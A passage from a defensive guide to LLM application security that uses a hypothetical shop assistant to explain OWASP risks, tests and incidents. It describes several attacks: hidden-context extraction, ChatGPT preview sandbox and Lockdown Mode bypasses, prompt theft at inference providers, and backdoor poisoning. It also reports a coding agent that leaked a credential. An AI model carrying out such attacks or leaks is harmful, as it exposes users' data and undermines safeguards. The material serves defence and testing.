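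The shop's developers might respond by adding a line to the system prompt that forbids the assistant to reveal other customers' tickets. According to OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, such instructions can help, but the model may not always follow them. If the retriever supplies a forbidden passage 200 times a day and the model repeats its contents only once in 1,000 times, the shop will still have a leak every five days on average.

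A model that always declined would not solve the problem either. By the time it declines, the application has already sent the passage to the model provider and perhaps written it to a log, and the passage can still affect the rest of the reply or a tool call. The OWASP AI Exchange fails any retriever that returns unauthorised passages, whatever the model does next, because "the data has already left the trust boundary." There is reason to rate the finding as less severe than an actual disclosure, since no other customer has seen anything at that point, but the shop would still be depending on behaviour that could change with the next version of the model.

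The documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, describes how to apply the check during the search. The application first asks which documents the user may view, then passes that list to the vector store as a filter, so the search covers only those documents. Alternatively, the application can search everything and remove forbidden results before it assembles the context window. For this method, OpenFGA recommends fetching two to three times as many candidates as needed, but that may still be too few. If the assistant needs five passages and fetches 15, but the user may view only one in ten, an average of 1.5 will be left. Filtering first avoids this shortage, although the list of permitted documents can become very long.

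A company that serves many business customers from one system also has to keep their data separate. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends strict partitions between groups of users in the vector database. Without them, one customer may be able to infer information about another's documents even if everyone has to log in, according to SC Media's report on the 2026 edition. This is because requiring a login doesn't limit which documents a shared search uses.

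The permission check can also fail while the application is running. Some systems then search without the filter or return an old saved answer, and the OWASP AI Exchange notes that attackers can trigger such failures. If the shop's permission service stops responding, the retriever should return no customer documents. The assistant will be less helpful for a few minutes, but it won't show anyone else's tickets.

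### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

The, category's old name, system prompt leakage, suggested only that an outsider could read the developer's instructions. OWASP widened the category because an outsider may also be able to extract any other part of the hidden context, as Invicti explains. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from the security training company SecureFlag, adds that attackers can infer or reconstruct hidden context without seeing its wording. For example, a customer who asks the shop's assistant for refunds of 40, 50 and 60 dollars can work out the refund limit from the answers.

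Exposure matters mostly because it makes other attacks easier, so OWASP rates its severity anywhere from informational to critical. If a customer gets the shop's assistant to recite an instruction to be polite and brief, the shop has lost nothing. The refund tool's name and parameters are more useful to an attacker, who can target the tool in a later prompt injection. Revealing the 50-dollar limit is harmless if ordinary code enforces it, but if the limit exists only in the prompt, an attacker who reads it also learns that there may be no other check. Leaking an access key for the payment provider would be critical, because a thief could use it without going through the assistant.

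In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, a support chatbot's system prompt tells it to send customers with a certain membership code to a premium service. An attacker extracts the code and poses as a premium member. The underlying fault is that the application accepts a membership code from the conversation when it could look up the logged-in account. Rewording the prompt to make the code harder to extract would not fix this.

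OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context and to treat nothing in it as secret. Developers can follow this advice and still give the model confidential data, such as a customer's order record, if they treat the context window as visible to the current user. It may then contain that customer's own order, but not someone else's ticket, a staff note or a key. A company may still prefer to keep its prompts from competitors, as long as its security does not depend on keeping them secret.

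SecureFlag recommends checking that prompts and tool descriptions contain no credentials or other confidential data, and that controls outside the model enforce every important rule. A tester with access to the prompts and tool descriptions can do the first check by reading them. If a tester has only the chat window, the model may output what looks like its system prompt, but models can make up such text, so the application's owner has to compare it with the original before anyone reports a leak.

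### Two leaks without an attacker

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which sells project management software, launched a feature that let customers ask questions about their Asana data from other companies' AI tools. The feature was based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. On 4 June, Asana discovered that users might have been able to see other organisations' data. BeyondMachines attributes the exposure to a logic flaw in Asana's implementation, and no outsider had broken in.

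Nudge Security reports that the data at risk included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated the incident affected about 1,000 customers. According to UpGuard, Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the feature, so the estimate probably counts possible exposures, not confirmed ones. Asana took the server offline immediately and corrected the code. It sent the notices on 16 June, 12 days after the discovery, and let customers request logs to check whether anyone had seen their data. Lyons reported for The Register that the feature was unavailable for nearly two weeks.

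In the second leak, in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised some emails that companies had labelled as confidential. The companies had also set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that should have kept Copilot away from labelled items. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's notice of 3 February, in which the company blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

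Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. According to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), Microsoft confirmed it on 18 February and announced that it had deployed a fix worldwide, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* described the fix as still rolling out. Microsoft said that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorised to see. This fits the cause better than Intelligibberish's claim that Copilot gave the summaries to anyone who asked, because people's Sent Items and Drafts folders normally contain their own messages.

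The fault still removed a protection that customers relied on. An attack like EchoLeak can extract a confidential email only if Copilot has read it into the context window. The fault would also have been easy to miss in testing, because a tester who put one labelled email in the inbox and asked Copilot to summarise it would have seen the policy work.

### Four tests for document search

The OWASP AI Exchange describes tests for each stage of document search and recommends first confirming that the controls work in normal use. The kitchen shop could prepare by creating two test customers, Maya and Tom, each with an order and a resolved ticket, and a test account for a support employee. The pass criteria below apply the Exchange's tests to the shop.

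In the first test, the testers bypass the model and query the retriever directly with each account's credentials, then compare the results with the permissions in the ticketing system. The shop passes if Maya's searches return her own ticket and the public help articles but nothing from Tom's ticket, even when a search repeats his exact words. Her own ticket has to appear because an empty index would otherwise pass. A single forbidden passage is a failure, since the permission check is ordinary code and shouldn't vary from run to run. The testers should also repeat the searches with the permission service switched off and confirm that no customer's ticket comes back.

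If the shop removes forbidden results after the search, the vector store will still return Tom's ticket to the application. The testers then have to check the retriever's results after the filter has run, and the shop has to protect the application's login to the vector store as carefully as it protects the tickets.

The second test uses canaries, unique planted secrets whose later appearance shows that data has leaked. The Exchange's closest equivalent is a test document that testers send through the real import process. They confirm that the retriever finds it, then examine how the model responds. For the shop, the testers could put an invented reference number and an unusual invented fact in Tom's ticket and let the normal process add it to the store. They would then ask the assistant about the ticket many times from Maya's account, both directly and through related questions. The shop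 passes if Tom can retrieve the canary and it never appears in Maya's context window, replies or tool calls. The testers need the invented fact because a model may paraphrase a ticket without repeating its reference number. They also need the logged context windows, or they would miss every case in which the model received the ticket but declined to discuss it.

The third test covers deletion and access changes. Removing a document from the ticketing system does not automatically remove its passages, embeddings or saved replies. The testers ask a question that Tom's ticket answers, so that any cache saves the reply, and then delete the ticket. They also restrict a help article to staff. The Exchange sets no deadline for these changes to take effect, so the shop has to choose one, such as 15 minutes. The application passes if, after that time, no account can retrieve Tom's ticket or a saved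 reply based on it, and only the staff account can retrieve the article. Backups may keep the ticket for longer and need their own retention limit.

The fourth test assumes that an attacker can read the vector store, as a leaked database password or a copied backup would allow. The testers get the same access and try to recover text from the embeddings. If they fail, that is weak evidence of safety, because someone with more time or a better method might succeed. The shop's criterion should therefore cover access as well. The shop passes if the assistant's own login can search the store but not export it, if backups are unreadable without a separately stored key, and if the testers recover no names, addresses or reference numbers from a set of invented tickets. Using invented tickets also keeps the test from exposing real customers.

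The results apply only to the routes into the store that the testers tried. The OWASP AI Exchange counts an untested route as a finding. If the shop also indexes the photographs that customers attach to their tickets, but the testers planted canaries only in the text, their report should list the photographs as untested.

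## When is a model's output itself dangerous?

People use "unsafe output" for two different problems. A model's reply can harm the software that receives it, for instance when a browser runs a script contained in the reply. A wrong reply can also mislead a person or lead to a bad automated decision. OWASP classifies the first problem as improper output handling and the second as misinformation. Respan describes them as unsafe use of output and incorrect output.

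The kitchen shop has to test separately for false replies and for replies that can harm software, because a reply can have either fault without the other. If the assistant tells a customer that the refund period is 60 days when it is 30, the reply won't damage a browser or a database, so a script filter would pass it. If the assistant accurately quotes a ticket that contains a script, a fact-checker would pass the reply, but the script may still take over the support dashboard.

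### What each output sink does with unchecked text

Text does nothing until a component interprets it, and components interpret the same characters differently. A browser displays the apostrophe in O'Brien, but a database reads it as the end of a value if the query was built carelessly. No single cleaning step can therefore make a reply safe everywhere. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends encoding the text according to where it will be used, a practice much older than language models.

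| Output sink | What it does with unchecked text | Long-known control |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Runs scripts and shows fake forms as part of the page | Encoding, an allow-list of formatting, a content security policy |
| Database | Executes a query whose structure the text has changed | Parameterised queries, an account with few rights |
| Shell | Runs the text as operating system commands | No direct execution, or a sandbox |
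| File system | Opens or overwrites a file outside the intended folder | File names that the application chooses |
| Terminal | Acts on control codes that hide text or move the cursor | Removing the codes or printing them visibly |
| Code editor | Saves the text as code or settings that take effect later | Code review, scanning, approval of changes to settings |
| Link or image preview | Contacts the address in the text and sends any data the address contains | An allow-list of addresses, no automatic loading |

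Encoding for a browser replaces the characters that begin markup with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. The shop wants bold text and links in its replies, so it can't encode everything. Its code has to keep those elements, restrict where the links lead and remove all other markup. A script is more dangerous in the support employee's browser than in the customer's, because in the dashboard it can do whatever the employee can, perhaps including opening every customer's orders.

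OWASP recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output. These work well when the developer writes the query and the model supplies only a value, such as an order number. Some applications let the model write the whole query so that employees can ask for sales figures in plain English. Parameters give no protection there, because the model also chooses the commands. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user of such an application asks for a query that deletes every table. The dependable control is to limit the permissions of the database account the application uses. If the account can only read the sales tables, the deletion fails however the model words the query. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also recommends strict query builders, which assemble queries from a limited set of parts.

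The same centre advises developers never to pass model output to a shell automatically. Developers of coding agents can't follow that advice literally, since much of what these agents do is run commands. The agents therefore need a sandbox with few files, no passwords and little or no network access. Sandboxes can also fail. Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, describes a flaw in the open-source agent Auto-GPT (CVE-2023-37274) that let code escape the sandbox after text on a hostile website led the agent to use a file name that pointed outside the intended folder. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

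Terminals are a newer worry for AI applications because they act on ANSI escape codes, short sequences that change colours or move the cursor. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows that a tool's response can hide text from the user, but not from the model, by giving it the same colour as the background. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, such codes can also clear the screen and imitate a program's own prompts. This undermines human approval, because an employee may not see all of a command before approving it in a terminal.

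In a code editor, the harm can come much later. A coding assistant may write a database query without placeholders, and the flaw stays in the company's product until someone finds it. The main control is reviewing the code before it goes live, and that review has to cover settings files as well as programs, as the Kiro flaw showed.

Link and image previews let text in a model's output trigger network requests without a click, as EchoLeak showed in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Coralogix points out that in both this case and Auto-GPT's, the component that received the output carried out the harmful action.

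### The model as an untrusted user

OWASP's main rule is to "treat the model as any other user". When the shop's refund code receives a request from the model, it should run the same checks it would run on a web form filled in by a stranger, because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, and so has indirect access to any system that accepts that output.

Developers can easily miss this danger because the model's reply comes from the company's own server or a paid supplier. Many applications check text that comes in from outside but treat internal text as safe. Checking the customer's ticket on arrival is not enough, because the model may write markup that was not in the ticket.

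In one of OWASP's scenarios, a chatbot uses an extension that also offers administrative functions meant for a second, privileged model. The chatbot passes its reply straight to the extension, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance. The extension should have checked which model was calling it and whether that model was allowed to use the function.

The rule allows the model to have powers as long as its output is checked. The shop's assistant can issue refunds, which customers can't do for themselves. OWASP warns that improper output handling does more damage when the model has privileges beyond those of its users, so the refund tool needs stricter checks than a tool that only looks up opening hours.

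### Testing a sink without the model

A tester can check much of this without persuading the model to write anything dangerous. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the layer that should reject them, and testing how the application displays links, formatting and code. The shop's testers could replace the model with a short program that returns fixed, harmless marker text, then watch what each sink does with it.

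| Sink at the shop | Marker text | The shop passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's page and support dashboard | A unique word inside a harmless formatting tag that the shop doesn't allow | The word appears and the formatting has no effect |
| Order search | The surname of a test customer called O'Brien | The search finds O'Brien's order without an error |
| Image display | The address of an image on the testers' own server | The server receives no request |
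| Staff terminal | A unique word after a code that changes its colour | The code is missing or visible as text |
| Refund tool | Requests for 50 dollars and 50.01 dollars on two eligible test orders | The tool pays the first and rejects the second |

The terminal test should examine the characters themselves, since text that is invisible on a white background may be easy to read on a black one. The refund test needs the valid request because, without it, a tool that rejected everything would pass.

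These tests give the same result each time, as long as the code and settings stay the same. If the model writes a forbidden tag in one conversation out of 1,000, testers using the chat window would need about 3,000 independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the stand-in program they need one, and the shop can repeat the test automatically after every software change.

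The stand-in has to deliver its text at the point where the model's reply would arrive, or the text may skip a filter that real replies pass through. The text also has to reach every place that displays a reply, including notification emails and the mobile app. A failed test proves that a sink is unsafe, but testers have to attack the complete application to learn how often the model would trigger the fault.

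### Two flaws in ChatGPT's HTML preview

ChatGPT can display HTML code from a conversation as a working web page in a preview. The page may contain any code, so ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox. The sandbox should keep the page away from the application's data, such as login cookies, and stop it from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. In October and November 2026, two security companies disclosed separate ways around these limits.

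The flaw that Check Point found also defeated Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the setting limits or turns off live web access, images in replies, file downloads, agent mode and several other features. OpenAI first offered it on enterprise plans and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June 2026. The setting is meant to restrict the external channel, the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta, so that an injected instruction that gets through cannot send data out.

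The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) attributes the weakness to pop-up windows. ChatGPT's own code intercepted direct attempts to open a window, but the underlying browser permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them leave the sandbox. The protection in effect relied on the interception. Check Point found a way past it, and a page opened this way was free of the sandbox's restrictions. An attacker could have used it to steal chat data or show a fake ChatGPT update, and in the desktop application the theft needed no click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

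Parameter's flaw was more serious because it let an attacker act as the victim. An attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation through the normal sharing feature and send someone the link. When a logged-in user opened it, the attacker's code ran with that user's access to ChatGPT and could read private conversations.

The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) points out that the sandbox worked as designed. The failure was in the main ChatGPT page, where a component for displaying graphs accepted messages without checking who had sent them. Code in the preview could therefore pass markup to the trusted page, which displayed it outside the sandbox. ChatGPT's content security policy blocked the most direct way to run a script, but it allowed an outside site that the researchers could use to run one anyway. EchoLeak had relied on a similar gap.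 Putting a site on an allow-list also permits whatever outsiders can make that site do, which may be more than the developers intended.

Blocking that site alone would not have fixed the underlying flaw. Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and by 26 October OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to reject the messages. OpenAI first rated the flaw P2, then raised it to P1, its most serious category. Parameter demonstrated the theft only between separate test accounts and did not report any real attacks. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought the 5,000-dollar reward was a bit low for such a serious flaw.

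Check Point told The Hacker News that these were different vulnerabilities in the same component. The September fix came a month before Parameter's report, so a retest of pop-ups would have passed while the graph component remained vulnerable. A more demanding test would check the guarantee itself. Testers could put a harmless page in the preview and check that it cannot contact their server or change anything in the main page, whichever browser feature it uses.

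Even that test could have missed Parameter's flaw if the testers had used an otherwise empty conversation, because the attack needed a graph and a preview together. An application with 12 display features has 66 possible pairs. Testing them all by hand is tedious, but a program can do it using harmless markers. The researchers also kept working after their attack first succeeded. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) recounts that the first working version required the victim to use an app that the researchers controlled. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a much less dangerous flaw.

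Training the model to ignore instructions in untrusted content would not have protected Parameter's victims, because the attacker was an ordinary user of the original conversation and the victims didn't have to ask the model anything. Earlier in the year, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described another way for data to leak, from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code.

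Willison (2026) argued in June that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, described Lockdown Mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, for whom the protection is worth losing some features. Both statements are reasonable and consistent with the September fix. But until that fix, the people who most needed protection, and had given up features to get it, were still exposed through a feature that Lockdown Mode left on.

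### How a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

OWASP's 2026 definition of misinformation covers incomplete and unsupported output as well as false statements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The causes include hallucination (the model fluently making things up), ambiguous prompts and biased data. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM* attributes the main risk to people or systems trusting the output and acting on it. For example, an invented fact becomes a security problem as well as a quality problem when it triggers a payment.

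Suppose a customer asks the kitchen shop for an 18-dollar refund 45 days after buying a kettle. The policy allows 30 days, but the assistant misreads it as 60 and calls the refund tool. The code checks ownership, earlier refunds and the amount, but not the date, so the request passes. If the shop receives 400 refund requests a day and the assistant makes this mistake in 2% of them, it will issue eight wrong refunds a day, worth 144 dollars at 18 dollars each.

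The shop can prevent this by adding the purchase date to the checks, and it can do the same for any other fact in its records. Code can't establish whether a lid is really cracked, so the shop has to set a limit on how much money it will risk on the assistant's judgement and send larger claims to staff. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends that a qualified person or trusted source check any answer that affects safety, money, legal position or security. Applied literally, that advice would require such a check for even an 18-dollar refund, which suits a bank better than a shop with a low limit.

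Errors are harder to trace through longer chains of agents. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket. An engineer spends three hours looking for the fault before discovering that it doesn't exist. If a second agent had read the ticket and changed the software, the company might have found only an unexplained change, several steps away from the invented fault.

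### Testing for groundedness and unauthorised promises

A reply is grounded if the sources that the model received support the reply's claims. OWASP recommends requiring authoritative and current sources and verifying claims before the application acts on them. To test groundedness, the shop could write 300 realistic questions and draw the reference answers from its policies. It should include some questions that the documents don't answer, to check whether the assistant admits that it doesn't know or passes the question to staff. Reviewers would split each reply into claims and mark each one as supported by the retrieved passages, contradicted by them or absent from them.

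The reviewers need to see those passages. If the document search missed the right one, the search is at fault, and a better model may not help. If the assistant received the right passage and still said 60 days, the fault lies in the model or its instructions. A grounded reply can also be false. If the shop shortens its refund period but leaves the old policy in the document store, an assistant that quotes the old policy accurately will be wrong. The test should score correctness separately from groundedness, against a list of answers that staff have recently checked.

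If six of the 300 replies contain a wrong answer about refunds, the measured error rate is 2%. With a sample of that size, the true rate for similar questions could plausibly lie between 0.9% and 4.3%, which is about 4 to 17 wrong answers a day at 400 requests a day. An error rate from another company's chatbot would be a poor substitute, because the rate depends heavily on the documents, the questions and the model. The 300 questions should also match what customers really ask, because a set full of easy questions about delivery times would make the error rate look too low.

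An unauthorised commitment is a promise that the company never agreed to make. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests, for example, trying to make a car dealer's chatbot quote prices. Testers of the kitchen shop's assistant could ask for a discount, a longer guarantee or compensation for a late delivery, both politely and by pressing over several messages. The assistant passes if it offers only what the current policy allows. A person or another model has to read the replies, because a search for digits would miss "we'll replace it free of charge whenever it breaks".

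The severity of a failure depends on the setting. The Exchange asks testers to consider whether a quoted price would be legally binding and what disclaimers the user saw. For offensive or dangerous content, it says severity depends on the audience and on how easily people could find the same material elsewhere. It also advises against dismissing a failure with severe consequences just because it seldom appears in tests.

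Companies have known about the legal risk for some time. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a traveller won a case against the airline after its chatbot gave wrong information. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, a Japanese translation of the entry, lists the case as an example. The shop can reduce this risk by having ordinary code insert prices and the terms of guarantees from its database, and by sending every real offer as a separate confirmation. The assistant might still promise too much in conversation, so the shop needs the test as well.

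### Does tenth place mean lower risk?

Improper output handling was second on OWASP's list in 2023, fifth in 2025 and tenth in 2026. These rankings don't show whether the risk itself declined, because they would look the same if all ten risks had doubled or halved. It may have declined in some applications, since the controls are well known and many tools for building websites now encode text by default.

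Invicti thinks the category fell because the other risks became more urgent, not because this one diminished. That is possible, but the ranking doesn't establish it either. The category also grew in 2026, so the 2025 and 2026 rankings are not quite comparable. Classification could also hide cases, because someone sorting incident records could file a script in a chatbot's reply under data disclosure, or treat it as an ordinary website flaw and leave it out of an AI database.

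The two ChatGPT flaws became known after OWASP published the list on 3 August, so they did not affect the ranking. Adding two records to a count of 6,639 would hardly have changed it. A count also gives a flaw that exposes private conversations through a single link the same weight as a minor display error.

The shop's risk from improper output handling depends on what it has connected to the model. Its assistant displays links in a dashboard that employees use to handle customers' orders, and it sends requests to a tool that pays out money. The risk would be small if the assistant showed only plain text and called no tools. The marker tests for the links and the tool requests take little effort and are repeatable, so the shop has good reason to run them before it starts on several of the categories that OWASP ranks higher.

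## What can go wrong in bought-in models, packages and services?

The kitchen shop's developers wrote only a small part of their assistant. Other companies and volunteers supplied the rest, and a fault in any of it can undo the shop's own checks. OWASP's 2026 list covers these risks under supply chain (fourth) and data and model poisoning (fifth).

### What the assistant depends on

The shop rents its main language model. Suppose it also downloads a small open model to compute embeddings and connects to another company's parcel-tracking tool server (a program that offers tools to the main model). It also gives the agent a returns-handling "skill" (a folder of instructions and scripts).

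In the table, weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes.

| Component | What a compromise would allow | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Wrong output, perhaps only when a secret trigger appears | A signature or hash from the publisher |
| Model file | Running an attacker's code as soon as software loads the file | A format that can't hold code, scanning, loading in isolation |
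| Software packages | Running code with the application's access to keys and customer data | Pinned versions and hashes, scanning, isolation |
| Tool server | Injected instructions in tool descriptions or results, misuse of the shop's login | Inventory, pinned versions, few permissions |
| Agent skill | Harmful instructions or scripts that the agent follows | Review as program code, pinning, a sandbox |
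| Data set | Poisoned behaviour after fine-tuning | Records of origin, restricted editing, sample checks |
| Hosted model provider | Reading or changing any prompt and reply | A fixed choice of provider, canaries, proof of which code runs |

Model files in Python's pickle format, which many older models use, can contain malicious commands that run when the file is loaded. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them. *The AI supply chain* (Kharat, 2026) cites a report in which the security vendor JFrog counted 495 malicious models in public registries. Those registries hold millions of models, so a company can't tell from the count how likely it is to download a malicious one.

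Tool servers and skills are newer, and companies have adopted tool servers faster than they have developed ways to vet them, according to Red Canary's *AI infrastructure*. Vuksan (2026) argues in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* that nearly all of the year's incidents with AI agents came through the software supply chain. That claim depends on which incidents one counts, and Vuksan heads ReversingLabs, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks.

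An AI bill of materials is an inventory of an application's models, data sets, packages and services, with the version and source of each. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*, companies test the finished product but rarely ask what went into it. The inventory should cover more than software packages. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats data, models, applications and infrastructure as separate sources of risk.

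A bill of materials is most useful when someone announces that a component has been compromised, because the company can look up whether it uses the affected version. It doesn't make the components safe, since even an accurate list can include a malicious package.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application call many model providers in the same way. Companies also run it as a gateway, a shared server that all their requests to models pass through. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that a single gateway can hold the keys for every provider it uses, as well as permissions in the company's cloud account.

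On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's automated build process used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised earlier that month. They probably used the compromised scanner to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials, then uploaded their own versions directly to PyPI.

The malicious code collected passwords and cloud keys from the computer and sent them out. In version 1.82.7 it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the computer used LiteLLM.

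The attack was discovered because a mistake in the attackers' code made a developer's computer run out of memory. The developer had LiteLLM only because a tool server in their code editor depended on it and had downloaded it automatically.

Daniel Hnyk of the research company FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes the two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. The number of victims could be much lower, since automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, but a single infected build system may hold credentials for many others. Hnyk's team also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed a malicious version to be installed.

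The package came from the official registry, so checking its source would not have helped. An application pinned to an earlier version would have been protected, because it would not have downloaded the new releases. Pinning to a hash is safer still, because a version label can sometimes be moved to different code. In the Trivy attack, the attackers redirected existing labels to malicious code, and a pinned hash would have exposed the change.

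Pinned software also misses security fixes until someone updates it. The shop could wait a week before installing routine releases and make exceptions for urgent fixes. Even a one-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM versions, although waiting only helps if someone else discovers the problem first.

Attackers kept targeting LiteLLM after the bad versions were removed, and a badly configured gateway is vulnerable even with a clean copy of the package. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes later attacks on gateways that companies had left exposed to the internet, in which intruders harvested credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

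### How Dragos traced leaks with planted secrets

A company that rents a model can't inspect the provider's computers, but it can put a secret in a prompt and watch whether anyone uses it. The security company Dragos tested widely used AI services this way between July and November 2026, sending about two million prompts. Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November.

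Each prompt carried unique links and credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Constantin (2026) explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the keys worked but belonged to empty accounts, so a thief could log in but would find nothing to steal.

Suppose Dragos sends a random key to one provider in one request and records the time, model and privacy setting. Nobody could realistically guess the key, so anyone who later logs in with it must have obtained that prompt or a copy of it. The login record shows when the key was used and from which network address. If Dragos sent the same key to two providers, it couldn't tell which one had leaked it.

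If someone uses a secret from a prompt, the secret identifies that prompt but not necessarily the computer that leaked it, because a request may pass through several companies' computers. A login followed by a search for more passwords is stronger evidence of theft than an opened link, because software may open links automatically to check whether they are safe.

Dragos found that attackers had stolen data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some of those keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attacker must therefore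 have been copying traffic near where it entered the provider's systems.

The attackers tested some keys within hours, looked for stored files and further credentials, and tried to create their own user accounts. One attacker used secrets from two of the providers on the same rented server, which suggests the attacker had broken into both. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. This is a reasonable inference, because someone copying all incoming traffic has no obvious way to pick out a researcher's prompts.

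Dragos did not name the three providers. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) disclosed a leak of some prompts that customers had sent to its hosted models in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents had put a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts that staff had collected for software testing, and an intruder downloaded them, along with five decoy credentials that researchers had planted. The intruder did not have to break into the servers that ran the models, because the company had kept copies of the prompts elsewhere.

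On one inference marketplace, where resellers compete to handle requests, some sellers also collected customers' data without breaking in. They offered the lowest prices and logged whatever customers sent. The Hacker News describes a seller on a home internet connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in manually. One planted key had reached this seller through a different gateway, which forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The gateway's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped this practice.

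A customer's bill of materials would have listed that gateway but not the seller behind it. When Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems it could not identify. It also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so a reseller can alter prompts as well as copy them.

These results don't give a leak rate for AI services in general. Dragos chose which services to test and how often, and a thief who copied prompts without using the secrets would have gone unnoticed.

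### Requests marked zero data retention

Zero data retention is a setting that should stop a provider from routinely storing prompts and replies after processing them. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had this setting. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. The provider may have kept its promise in those cases, because an intruder can copy a request while the provider is processing it.

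Other results suggest that some companies ignored the setting themselves. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October, including those in about two thirds of the requests marked as zero data retention or "no data collection". The same software also visited links in prompts sent to US companies that resold the lab's models, so choosing an American host did not always prevent this.

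In one case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. However, they could also have got it from a log containing only the links.

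MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, described such a log in a notice of 24 November, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises. According to the notice, a security monitoring system extracted and stored links from some requests, including some marked as zero data retention, and automatically opened some of the links. MiniMax said that it had found no sign of other prompt content reaching third parties, and that it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed. Even if that account is complete, a private link can itself be confidential and may give access to a document.

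OpenRouter, a gateway that sends customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. It removed three providers and made 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models) ineligible for zero data retention. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says some of these endpoints were excluded as a precaution, so not all 125 were proven to leak data. The company found no breach of its own systems and notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous checks and wants evidence from providers before it restores an endpoint's eligibility.

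If the kitchen shop used OpenRouter, it could restrict requests to endpoints that still qualify and exclude providers that may store data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* warns that opting out of training is not enough, because a provider may keep prompts without training on them. Buying directly from the company that runs the model would remove the intermediaries but would not protect the shop from a breach at that company.

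Some providers offer stronger evidence than a promise by running the model on hardware that signs a certificate, called an attestation, identifying the code on the machine. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that a customer can check the certificate before sending a prompt. However, the attestation doesn't show that the code is free of flaws. Phala, which runs models only on such hardware, published a preliminary incident report for November, one of three provider notices that OpenRouter links to.

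### How 250 documents can poison a model

An attacker could try to poison a model at the shop by submitting misleading tickets, hoping that the developers would later fine-tune it on them. A poisoned model may behave normally until its input contains a trigger, a word or phrase the attacker chose. Researchers call this a backdoor.

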